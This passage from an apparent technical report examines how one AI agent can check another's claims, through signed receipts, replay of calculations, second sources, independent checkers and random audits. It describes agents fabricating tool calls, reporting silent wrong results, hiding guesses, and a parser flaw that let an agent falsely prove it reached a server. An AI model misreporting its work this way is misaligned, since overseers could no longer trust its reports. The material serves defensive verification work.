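| AP2, a payment protocol | A signed permission to buy | 504 (70.8%) |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | All three of their checks | 365 (51.3%) |
| PCM | Records tied to each claim | 10 (1.4%) |

Much of this gap exists because AP2 and Verifiable Intent are designed for payment permissions. They caught most of the false approvals, but 450 of the false messages were about tests, servers and files. A SCITT receipt proves that a record is in a log, but nothing in SCITT ties the record to the claim, so a sender can attach a genuine record of a different event.

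Ghosh designed PCM, the system being tested, and built the six rival models from their specifications instead of running the actual software. The 1.4% also comes from a second run of the benchmark. In the first, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, 13 of them for reasons other than outdated evidence. Because of one flaw, PCM read the address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, although a Mac connects to 127.0.0.1, so an agent could "prove" that it had reached a server it never contacted. Ghosh fixed the flaws and added 47 messages before the second run. The results are good evidence that a receiver needs rules linking claims to records, but much weaker evidence of how PCM would do against attackers who look for new flaws.

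### Stale evidence

The ten messages that PCM accepted show a limit of all such records. A record that the tests passed on Monday is still true on Tuesday, even after a change has broken the code. The sender chooses which records to attach, so it can include Monday's pass and leave out Tuesday's failure.

Ghosh recommends three precautions. The receiver can refuse evidence older than a certain age. If it knows when the code last changed, it can require evidence from after that time. For a file, it can compare the digest of its own copy with the digest in the claim. This last check is the strongest because it detects any later change to the contents, whoever made it.

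Ghosh has also designed two improvements for a later version of PCM. In the first, the sender must attach every record from its session since the event, in an unbroken chain, which adds about 1 KB per record. The receiver would then see any later failure of the same tests, unless it happened in another session. In the second, the executor records exactly which version of the code it tested, so the receiver can compare it with the version it is about to use. The second seems better for tests because it doesn't depend on seeing every later event.

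Checks of this kind worked in a small experiment on computer networks. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) took the evidence from three completed tasks and presented each set three times after a fault had made it outdated. A checker that read only the contents accepted the outdated evidence all nine times, while one that also looked at where and when the evidence originated never accepted it. Adding a language model to the second checker made no difference.

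The receiver must then decide what to do with evidence that is sound but old. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents that gives each fact two labels, one for how well the evidence supports it and one for whether its source has changed since. If an answer depends on any fact whose source has changed, the system refuses to give it and names the source that the agent must check again. Refusing is safer than attaching a warning, which the agent could ignore. In the refund example, the verdict would be "confirmed" for "the tests passed on Monday" and "undecided" for "the code works now".

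### NabaOS: receipts where the software sees the calls

PCM requires a separate signer and executor, which is a lot to set up for one person's email assistant. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents a lighter system called NabaOS. The software that carries out the model's tool calls writes a receipt for each one, with the tool's name, digests of the input and output, the number of results, some key facts and the time. The model must cite the receipt behind each statement in its answer and mark the statement as an observation or an inference. An ordinary program then checks each statement against its receipt. If the model reports five emails from Alice and the receipt lists three, the program flags the error.

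Each receipt carries an HMAC, a digest that only someone with a secret key can compute. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt. But checking an HMAC takes the same key as making one, so a receiver in another organisation would need a key that also lets it forge receipts. A public-key signature, as in PCM, avoids this. In Basu's format, the HMAC covers the digest of the output but not the separate count and facts, so a careful checker would recompute these from the output.

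When NabaOS hands a task to an outside agent whose tool calls it can't see, such as one that browses the web on its own, it has no receipts and relies on replay instead. It fetches every web address the agent cites and repeats any deterministic calculation. It also checks the answer's format and dates, and consults other sources for important facts.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error:

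| Planted error | Main check | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | Receipt | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found", although the tool returned results | Receipt | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | Receipt | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | Receipt | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as an observation | Receipt and the model's own label | 82.3% |
| A web address that the agent never fetched | Fetching the address again | 78.4% |

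The six types were equally common, so the average is about 87%, slightly below the 91% that Basu reports for the whole benchmark. NabaOS also flagged 4% of the error-free scenarios. Basu gives no separate figure for repeated calculations. Like Ghosh, Basu built both the system and the test, and real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

Fetching a web address again did worst partly because websites block some requests and pages change. Finding the cited fact on the page also shows only that the source is real. A record made at the time is needed to show that the agent opened it. Checking receipts added less than 15 milliseconds per answer, compared with 200 to 500 for the checks that use the network.

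### What a receipt does not establish

Several people have proposed standard formats for agent receipts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, sets out one of them. The draft is on the IETF's own site, but it is an individual proposal and not a standard. It defines a signed record for each action an agent takes, and it is unusually explicit about what a valid receipt leaves open. A receipt does not establish that:

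- the agent acted correctly, safely or wisely;
- the inputs it recorded were true or complete;
- the person it names approved this exact action before it ran;
- the system that received the request carried it out;
- anything changed in the physical world.

A receipt with the status "EXECUTED" means that the agent's side sent the request or tried to. The payment system may still have refused it. Even a message from that system confirming success is only its own report, which Toraman distinguishes from the effect itself.

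The approver's name in such a receipt is just text, so a receipt that names someone who never held a key passes the same checks as one that names the real approver. PCM does better here because its signer logs an answer from a person it has identified, but it can't show that Alice read the terms before she agreed.

Toraman also warns against drawing conclusions from missing or damaged evidence. A receiver that gets no acceptable evidence of an approval can't conclude that nobody approved. It should treat an unreadable checkpoint as a fault in the checkpoint, not as a sign that someone altered the records. PCM is stricter and rejects a message whose attached evidence doesn't verify. The two rules suit different decisions, so if the proof is damaged, B should hold back the $120 but shouldn't tell other agents that A lied.

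The service that performs an action is often better placed to write the receipt than anyone on the agent's side. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a protocol in which the service signs a receipt for each call and submits it to a public log, which returns an inclusion proof. For a refund, the payment system would sign the receipt, so B wouldn't have to trust A's operator to record the payment truthfully. However, this requires the service to support the protocol. B would also need the agent's owner to share the receipt's contents, because the service encrypts each receipt so that only the owner can read it.

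### Replay and signed records compared

| | Replay | Signed records |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the receiver trusts | Its own software and the source of the data | Whoever wrote the record and whoever holds the signing key |
| What it can check | Calculations and lookups whose inputs still exist | Past events, including approvals and payments |
| What it misses | Who did the original work, and whether anyone did it | False entries, events that the recorder didn't see, and later changes |
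| What it costs | Doing the work again for every check | Setting up a recorder before the event; each check is then cheap |

Both methods can confirm a command that always succeeds, and both can confirm a correct operation on wrong data.

Replay can take a fraction of a second for an average or hours for a large set of tests. A PCM message with one claim is 4.2 to 6.1 KB, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof, and takes about a millisecond to check. The sender also waits about a second for a new checkpoint. The second log that Dai and colleagues kept needed about as much storage as the logs it checked. These overheads are all small, but the recorder must already be running when the event happens, because a missing record can't be replaced later.

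Secure hardware is an alternative to a signed log. *Agent-OSI* (2026) explains that this hardware can attest to which program ran and adds little delay, but the receiver must trust the hardware, which has known weaknesses.

Signed records also concentrate trust in the signer's key. In PCM, anyone who steals that key can forge messages, grants and log records. Independent witnesses that countersign each checkpoint make forged log records easier to detect, but they don't protect messages or grants. Replay doesn't depend on such a key, and several receivers can each repeat the work on their own machines.

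A receiver will usually want both signed records and re-runs. For the $120 refund, B needs a record of Alice's approval, because no calculation can recreate it. For the tests, B can ask for an attested record that names the code version and, if the refund matters enough, re-run them on that version. A record can show that A fetched the order yesterday, but B should also fetch it today, in case another agent has already refunded it. B can calculate the average refund from individual refund records that the payment system has signed.

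Replay can also help the receiver judge whether to trust an executor's other records. If the executor has logged 200 test runs, the receiver can repeat a few of them on the recorded versions of the code. If a test logged as passing fails, the receiver has reason to distrust all the executor's records, including those of events that nobody can repeat, such as approvals. Matching results are weaker evidence, because a dishonest executor could be truthful about everything that others can re-run and lie only about approvals.

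## When the data or the choice of operation is uncertain

Even if every agent records its operations honestly and every re-run matches, the $150 refund in the payments file may be wrong. A match shows only that this operation on these inputs gives this result, not that the inputs are true or that the operation is the right one for the receiver's question.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that checks computers in a network by re-running their logs, and explains that this cannot detect false input data. For example, a faulty weather station might report a breeze as a gale. If its software processes the false reading correctly, every re-run will also give "gale". To find the fault, the checker needs other information, such as readings from nearby stations or a satellite image.

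The paper also gives an example of a badly chosen rule. Each user of a shared storage system declares how much storage to contribute. If the rules allow zero, a user who contributes nothing passes the check, but that user would fail it if the rules set a minimum. Similarly, a receiver that asks only for "the typical refund" can't fault a sender for reporting the median.

### A refund of $150 that may have been $50

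Suppose an employee typed 150 for a March refund of $50. The true total is then $320, not $420, and the true mean is $64. That is below the $80 limit, so refunds should continue. Every re-run on the payments file will still give $84 because the file contains the error.

Such errors are uncommon in any one value but add up over a large file. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* reports six errors in 1,100 values that people had copied by hand from medical records, five of them typing errors. At that rate, a file of 200 values would have about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one error.

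If the sender has a reason to doubt the entry, it should send a range with the claim:

```
result:        84.00 US dollars, from 5 records
in doubt:      record 5 is 150.00 but may be 50.00
range:         64.00 to 84.00
would settle:  the bank's record of refund 5
```

The receiver re-runs the calculation with each possible refund amount and applies its limit to both results. Here the two results lead to different decisions, so the receiver should look up the refund before relying on either. If the limit were $60, both results would exceed it and the receiver could pause refunds without knowing the true amount, while a $90 limit would let refunds continue.

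The receiver can also work out the amount at which the decision changes. The other four refunds total $270, and the mean of five exceeds $80 only if the total exceeds $400. So the receiver needs to know only whether the fifth refund was more than $130.

If several refund records are in doubt, the receiver can find the range of the mean refund by setting them all to their lowest possible values and then all to their highest. This works because raising any refund raises the mean. The ratio of refunds to sales is highest when refunds are set high and sales low. In some calculations, the effect of one value depends on the others, so the receiver may have to try many combinations.

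Using the middle of the range, $74, would be a mistake because it isn't the mean under either version of the data, and it would let refunds continue even if the $150 was correct.

A sender may not know that an entry is wrong, or may not admit it. The receiver can still see that the $420 total is only $20 above the point where the decision changes. If any one of the five refunds were overstated by $20, that would be enough to reverse the decision, so the amounts are worth checking against another source even if nobody has questioned them.

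### How often agents notice wrong data

The receiver shouldn't count on the sender to notice that its data is wrong. In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) gave agents the price of a product, which was sometimes wrong, and asked them to decide how much to order. The wrong price led to a substantially wrong order in 60% of cases with the cheapest of four Claude models and 62% with the most expensive, which cost about 15 times as much to run. None of the models flagged a problem with the data.

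A more capable model didn't help because the agents saw only the price, not its date or origin, so they couldn't tell it was out of date. In a pilot, an agent with vaguer instructions avoided the harm only because it largely ignored the price.

Agents sometimes notice that data is out of date when a tool's output contains a clue, such as the year. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agents were asked for India's current population, and a tool returned a figure from the 2011 census. Three reported it as current, while two noticed the year and gave the latest figure.

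Besanson also compared two automatic checks, one that read only the values and one that also checked properties such as the data's age and format. Each check saw 100 cases of each fault:

| Fault in the data | Detected from values alone | Detected with the additional checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated price | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Two sources that contradict each other | 100% | 100% |
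| Unit changed without notice | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong but plausible value | 0% | 0% |

A $50 refund entered as $150 would fall in the last row. The second check had no rule for the last two faults, so a better set of rules might catch some of them. A rule that flags unusually large refunds would catch the $150 entry, but it would also flag correct large refunds. A second source is more informative because it can show what the amount should have been.

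The study covers only one kind of decision, and it uses planted errors and models from one company. Its explanation applies more widely, because no model can read a date that isn't in its input.

### What a match does to the probabilities

Suppose the receiver estimates that the source data is right with probability 0.9, that the operation answers its question with probability 0.95, and that the sender ran the operation and reported the result faithfully with probability 0.8. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

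0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684

A matching re-run removes the doubt about the sender's calculation, so the last factor becomes 1:

0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855

If the receiver did the first re-run correctly, a second one on the same data adds nothing. The source could still be wrong or the operation unsuitable, and getting 84 again doesn't make either less likely.

If the re-run doesn't match the sender's figure, the receiver rejects that figure but now has its own. The receiver's figure also has a 0.855 chance of being right, because it depends on the same source and operation.

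To get above 0.855, the receiver has to check the source or the operation. Suppose it finds a second source that confirms a correct amount with probability 0.9. The value of their agreement depends on *s*, the probability that the second source repeats an error in the first. If the two agree, the chance that the first is right becomes

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × *s*)

| Chance that the second source repeats an error | Chance that the source data is right, if the two agree | Chance that all three hold, after a matching re-run as well |
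|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| 50% | 0.942 | 0.895 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.855 |

In the last row, the second source is as likely to agree with a wrong amount as with a correct one, so the receiver learns nothing from agreement. This happens when the second source is a copy of the first.

These figures are only an illustration. The assumption of independence would fail if a dishonest sender chose the file and the operation, and a match would then be no evidence of the sender's honesty. The assumption is more reasonable if the receiver has chosen both.

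### Checkers that share an error

If three agents read the same payments file and all get 84, the receiver has good evidence about the arithmetic but only one source for the refund amounts. If all three also use a program that mishandles partial refunds, they will repeat that error.

Clinical researchers can catch typing errors with double data entry, which *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* defines as two people separately entering the data from the same form and a third resolving any differences. This would probably catch 150 typed for 50, since two people rarely make the same slip, but it wouldn't catch a wrong amount on the form itself. To catch that, the receiver could check the bank's record of the payment. The shop's accounting system may not help, because it may have imported the $150 from the payment system.

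Independently written code can expose programming errors, but separately written programs often contain the same ones. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment on human programmers, this time with AI agents. The agents wrote programs from one specification, and the 48 that passed an initial test were then run on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

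Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

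Taking a majority vote in groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. More than half of the 387 came from one very faulty program, which the other two programs in a group can easily outvote. But if two of the three share a mistake, the vote repeats it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain there would have been if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

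The receiver should use a different model where it can. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images, and all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Using a different model doesn't ensure independence, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models come from the same developer or are more accurate.

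*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives more encouraging figures. When three leading models judged whether agents' work met a list of requirements, their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Different models can therefore catch many of each other's errors. They are less useful when the mistake comes from an ambiguous instruction that they all interpret the same way.

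### When several operations are defensible

Sometimes there is no single correct operation. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The teams had made different but reasonable choices, such as which other factors to adjust for.

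Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents on three datasets, specifying the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. Another AI model checked whether the methods in the 4,946 runs were valid, and 3,303 runs passed. On a question about television news and political views, even the runs that passed gave different directions for the effect. A receiver could re-run any of these analyses and get the same result as the sender.

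The instructions also influenced the conclusions. Depending on the dataset, agents told to search hard for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. Only telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect of prior beliefs. Agents given opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Either way, a sender can run many defensible analyses and report the most convenient one.

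Agents also make such choices without mentioning them. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) took tasks that asked for a prediction of one column in a table and made them ambiguous. In a task about bicycle rentals, they renamed the correct column "val_1", added a plausible false one called "val_2" and asked the agent to "predict value". Across 51 such tasks, five agents chose the wrong column 39% to 63% of the time, and they never said they were guessing. Their silence is a more serious problem than the error rate, which is unsurprising because a guess between two plausible columns would be wrong about half the time.

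Letting an agent ask one question recovered much of the lost performance. But agents encouraged to ask also asked when the task was clear, and agents told to ask sparingly often guessed when the task was unclear. This is another reason for the receiver to define the quantity in its request.

If the receiver can't settle on one operation, it can try every defensible one. Suppose the shop's policy limits "the average refund" without saying whether partial refunds count, and the $40 refund was partial. Assume for now that the $150 is correct:

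| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five refunds | 84 | Pause |
| Mean without the partial refund | 95 | Pause |
| Median of all five refunds | 75 | Continue |

Both readings of "mean" lead to the same decision, so the receiver doesn't have to choose between them. Using the median would reverse that decision, so whoever wrote the policy should decide whether the median is an acceptable reading, preferably before anyone sees the results.

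### Conclusions that hold under every admissible rule

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, applied this approach to Inspect Evals, a large public collection of tests for AI models, to find out which published conclusions would still hold if the scoring rules changed. They call this "claim replay". In this report's terms, it re-runs the scoring on stored outputs without re-running the AI models.

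The main obstacle was missing evidence. Only 14 of the 124 tests in a fixed version of the collection had enough evidence to analyse. For the other 110, Qin and Tong recorded what was missing, such as the original outputs or a model's judgments of them. The code to run a test was often available, but a new run would produce new outputs and couldn't show how someone had reached the old conclusion.

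Where the evidence exists, the method has four steps:

1. People list the scoring rules that could reasonably apply. They mark each as admitted, disputed or excluded.
2. They state the exact claim, such as "model A has the best score" or "the full ranking is A, B, C".
3. A program applies each rule to the same stored evidence and answers the claim.
4. It collects the answers, first for the admitted rules and then with the disputed rules added.

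In symbols, with stored evidence *D*, a set of rules *F* and a claim *q*, the set of answers is

{ *q*(*V*(*f*; *D*)) : *f* in *F* }

where *V*(*f*; *D*) is the result of applying rule *f* to the evidence. If the set contains only one answer, the claim holds under every rule in *F*. Adding rules can only keep the set the same or enlarge it.

Qin and Tong illustrate this with AgentDojo, a test of how well agents resist attacks, which they analysed separately from the 124. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better:

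| Scoring rule | Status | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Admitted | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| All runs together | Admitted | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average over common groups of tasks | Disputed | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Conditional on usefulness | Disputed | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Worst group of tasks | Disputed | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Claude is the most resistant of these models under all five rules, so someone who wants the most resistant one can choose it without settling the dispute over scoring. Gemini comes second under both admitted rules, but GPT-4o-mini overtakes it under two of the disputed ones, so choosing between those two models does require settling the dispute.

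Qin and Tong chose this example deliberately, so it may be more reassuring than a typical one. They also drew ten tests at random. Three of these had enough evidence, and in all three the winner depended on the rule.

The answer also depends on which rules people think of. For BEIR, a set of search tests, the winner was the same under five rules but not under an exploratory list of 25. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analytical choices recovered from the agents in Bertran and colleagues' study didn't fit the prepared categories, and one such choice changed a conclusion. A receiver should therefore publish its list of rules and claim only that a decision holds under every rule on that list, not under every reasonable rule.

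### Checking choices against the data

Some choices are plainly wrong, and software can catch a few of them before they affect the result. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which an existing data-analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no problem. Re-running the agent's code would confirm such a result if the code always gives the same output.

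The RADAR system requires the agent to declare the inputs and settings of each operation. It checks these against the data it has observed and can reject the operation or return a warning. For example, suppose an agent selects rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The query would run without error and return no rows. RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the actual values only if it has a complete list of them, because "United States" might appear outside a partial preview.

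Another agent tried to put two top-five lists side by side without saying how to pair the entries. An ordinary database would pair every entry in one list with every entry in the other and return 25 rows. RADAR stops the operation and prompts for a pairing rule.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with the existing agent on 1,054 tasks. With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289, and cases where the agent delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. When they switched off RADAR's checks and repairs, silent errors rose to 377, so these features account for much of the improvement.

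The gains differed greatly by type of error. The table gives the share of delivered results with each type:

| Error | Existing agent | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong transformation, such as a bad merge | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection of data | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| All silent errors | 41.8% | 28.1% |

Software can detect a bad merge from the data alone, but it can detect a wrong scope only if it also has the question's requirements. In a case from *DAComp* (2025), an agent left out two required sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Its code could run without errors on the smaller set. A receiver that has the expected record count can catch this error with one comparison, as it can with a missing refund.

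### When the official test and the written requirement disagree

A widely accepted operation can also fail to answer the question. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task with an official test. The agent had to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue λ (a number) and its eigenvector *v* (a list of numbers) for a table of numbers *A*. The task instructions required *A* × *v* to equal λ × *v*, apart from small rounding differences.

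The agent's program passed the official test with the full score of 1.0. Sun and colleagues' verifier tried 4,083 tables and found one for which the program broke the written requirement. The table mixed numbers around 10²³ with numbers below 1. When the program subtracted two huge, nearly equal numbers, rounding reduced the difference to zero and made *v* wrong. A standard program handled the same table correctly, so the requirement could be met.

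The official test had missed the problem because it checked only one ordinary random table of each size. It ran the program on many more tables to measure speed but discarded the answers. A receiver that re-ran this test could truthfully report that the program passed it, but couldn't conclude that the program met the written requirement.

The verifier found the error because it set its requirements independently of the agent. One component reads only the task and some information about the starting state, and writes down what a correct solution must do. Other components propose checks for each requirement, run them and review the evidence. The verifier keeps the failing table, so anyone can repeat the check.

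This approach also produces errors. In another task, the agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. The verifier checked the answer against the agent's own ranking, which was wrong, and approved it. With a stronger model, the verifier never required the ranking to be right and checked only the contents of the agent's records and the delivered file. It gave a verdict of "partial" instead of an approval because one of these checks couldn't run. Both models approved a database repair after comparing it with the agent's own repaired database, and both rejected a correct program because they read one line of the task too literally.

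The reference answer can also be wrong. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) examined 660 columns in which agents' results differed from a benchmark's answers and attributed 33% of the mismatches to the benchmark. If an official test and a written requirement disagree, the receiver should report both results and ask whoever set the task which one to follow, rather than assume the stricter one is right.

### Is replay still worth doing?

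One objection to replay is that it is of little use if it can't detect false data or a badly chosen operation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. It examines nine systems that run research in a loop, using each result to plan the next step. Seven only re-ran the work mechanically. None of those built on language models demonstrated an externally validated check inside the loop. Such a system can repeat an experiment many times without establishing whether it was a good one.

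The objection is a good reason to add other checks, but re-running the operation is still worthwhile. In the probability example, one re-run raised the chance that all three conditions hold from 68.4% to 85.5%. Without the re-run, agreement with an almost independent second source would raise it to only about 76%. Using both raises it to 94.9%.

Re-running the operation helps less if the sender already calculates reliably. If the chance of faithful execution were 0.99 instead of 0.8, a matching result would raise the overall probability only from 0.846 to 0.855. The receiver would then do better to check the source.

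Replay also narrows the search for errors, because after a match any remaining error must lie in the source data or the choice of operation. In the example, the source is wrong with probability 0.1 and the operation is unsuitable with probability 0.05, so the receiver should normally check the source first. Without a re-run, it might question the bank about a figure that the sender had added up wrongly.

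### Wording the verdict

A verdict should state exactly what the receiver checked. "Verified: the average refund was $84" claims too much if nobody has checked the amounts. The verdict "confirmed" should apply to the calculation, with a separate statement about the data, the operation and the decision:

| What the receiver found | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| The re-run matches, and nobody has checked the amounts | "Confirmed: the mean of the five refunds in this file is $84. We have not checked the amounts against another source." |
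| The re-run matches, and the bank's records agree | "Confirmed: the mean is $84. The bank's records show the same five amounts." |
| The re-run matches, but an input is in doubt | "Confirmed for this file. Refund 5 may be $50 instead of $150. If so, the mean is $64 and refunds should continue. Decision: undecided." |
| The re-run matches, but the policy is ambiguous | "Confirmed: the mean is $84. The decision to pause is the same with or without partial refunds, but the median would reverse it." |
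| The re-run gives another result on the same file | "Contradicted: the sender reported $78, but the mean of the five refunds in this file is $84." |

Sun and colleagues use a finer scale than confirmed, contradicted and undecided. Their verifier uses "verified" only for conclusive evidence. It uses "supported" when the evidence depends on further assumptions, and lists them. "Partial" means that no check failed but at least one couldn't run. These grades are useful when a claim has many requirements, as software tasks often do. For a single calculation, the receiver can use the original three verdicts and state the assumption behind the result.

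An agent that returns an undecided verdict should also say what would settle the claim. For each of the 110 tests in their census, Qin and Tong record the first missing item and the least evidence that would allow an analysis. For the refund, the next agent would know which record to request if the verdict were "undecided until we see the bank's record of refund 5" rather than just "undecided".

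## How many claims to check, and where in a chain of agents

Every re-run, such as asking the bank about a refund, takes time and money. A receiver that handles hundreds of claims a day therefore has to decide which ones to check.

### When a single check is worth its cost

Replay is worth running if

cost of replay < (chance the claim is false) × (chance replay catches it) × (harm avoided)

A check is worth up to 4.5 cents (0.01 × 0.9 × $5) if 1% of a sender's claims are false, replay catches 90% of the false ones, and acting on a false one costs $5. Recalculating an average usually costs much less. Evidence-Carrying Termination added about a quarter of a cent to each run, and at that price a check would pay for itself even if only one claim in 1,800 were false.

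*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives the same rule from a mathematical model, but also accounts for the receiver's own mistakes, which checking an incoming claim can't catch. If the receiver gets 10% of its results wrong even when the incoming claims are correct, the check is worth 10% less, or about 4 cents.

The rule also leaves out false alarms. Recalculating an average from a fixed file hardly ever contradicts a true claim, but a language model used as a checker may do so regularly. Suppose it wrongly flags 4% of true claims. Among 1,000 claims, ten of them false, it would flag nine of the false ones and about 40 true ones. If each false alarm wastes 50 cents of somebody's time, the false alarms cost 2 cents per claim checked, which reduces the value of a check from 4.5 cents to 2.5. *HALLMARK* (2026),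 a test of tools that check citations, concludes that language models are worth using for this mainly where false items are common or a person reviews whatever the model flags.

A check is also useless if no result would change what the receiver does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, describe an agent that saved a shipping address sixty days ago. It can send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. They also identify a third case, in which the agent should decline without checking.

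For example, take a claim with a 1% chance of being false and a nearly free check that is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Holding back the action costs $1. If the check contradicts the claim, the chance that the claim is false rises only to 8.3%, because most contradictions are false alarms. If the check confirms the claim, the chance falls to 0.11%. The best decision then depends on the harm:

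| Harm if the claim is false | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Less than $12 | Go ahead without checking |
| $12 to $892 | Check, and go ahead only if the claim is confirmed |
| More than $892 | Hold back without checking |

A more reliable check widens the middle range in both directions, so an exact re-run can be worthwhile for a $5 harm when a 90% reliable opinion isn't.

In simulated tasks, a system that chose its checks this way spent 33.9% less on checking than a version with a fixed policy. By the study's measure, neither let any harmful actions through. Both were also very cautious. The first let 44% of actions go ahead, and the fixed-policy version let 39%.

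### What a random sample can find

To use the cost rule, the receiver needs to know how often the sender's claims are false. It can estimate this by checking a random sample.

Suppose a sender makes 100 claims, five of them false, and the receiver checks 20. It finds no false claim only if all five are among the 80 it didn't check. The chance of this is 80/100 for the first false claim, 79/99 for the second if the first was missed, and so on:

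(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) = 0.319

The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 68%. For *N* claims, *k* of them false and *s* checked, the general formula is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formula assumes that replay exposes every false claim it is used on. With ten false claims among the 100, the chance rises to 90%. With only one, it is 20%.

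*IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing companies that run language models, points out that the number of checks needed depends on the share of false items and the confidence required, not on the total number of items. If 5% of claims are false, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the sender makes ten thousand claims or ten million. Far more checks are needed when each one is likely to miss a false claim. In an example from *IMMACULATE*, the provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check has only a 1% chance of detecting cheating on the request it examines, so the auditor needs about 3,000 checks.

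If all 59 sampled claims match, the receiver can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the sender's claims are false. It can use that figure in the cost rule until the sender changes its model or tools. But the receiver learns little about any particular claim outside the sample. If the only false claim among 100 is the one that authorises a $10,000 refund, a receiver that checks 20 at random will miss it four times out of five. The receiver should check every claim whose potential harm justifies a check and sample the rest.

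Several receivers can also share the work, much as PeerReview assigns several witnesses to each computer. If three receivers each check 20 of the 100 claims at random and share their verdicts, the chance of catching a single false claim rises from 20% to 49%.

### Choosing the sample after the claims are fixed

A dishonest sender that knows which claims the receiver will check can tell the truth in those and lie in the others. The sender should therefore commit to its claims before anyone chooses which ones to check. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this to companies that train models for customers. The company seals a record of every training step before the auditor picks the steps to re-run. If the auditor picks ten of 200 steps, the chance of picking at least one false step is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are.

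The sender may also suspect that the checker is singling it out, or has agreed not to check another sender. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a way to select records that nobody can manipulate. After the deadline for logging records, a public source releases a random number. Software combines this number with each record's digest, computes a new digest and treats the result as a number between 0 and 1. If that result is below the published audit rate, say 0.2, an auditor checks the record. Anyone can repeat the calculation to see whether the auditor skipped a record.

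Checking suspicious claims first can save work, but only if false claims look suspicious. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by unusual changes in the model's error and in the size of its updates. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the steps ranked most unusual included nine of the 15 with a wrong learning rate (a setting for how far each step changes the model), but only one of the 15 that the company had skipped. On a smaller model, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with wrong learning rates. When it picked out none of the skipped steps, the audit took 38% longer than a purely random one. The researchers also set the sample sizes knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A receiver that ranks claims should therefore still choose a good part of its sample at random.

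### When the threat of a check deters lying

Random checks can discourage deliberate lies even in claims that nobody checks. Let *g* be the sender's gain from an undetected lie, *L* its loss if the receiver catches it, and *p* the chance of a check, assuming that every check exposes the lie. The sender expects to gain (1 − *p*)*g* and to lose *pL*, so lying doesn't pay if

*pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*

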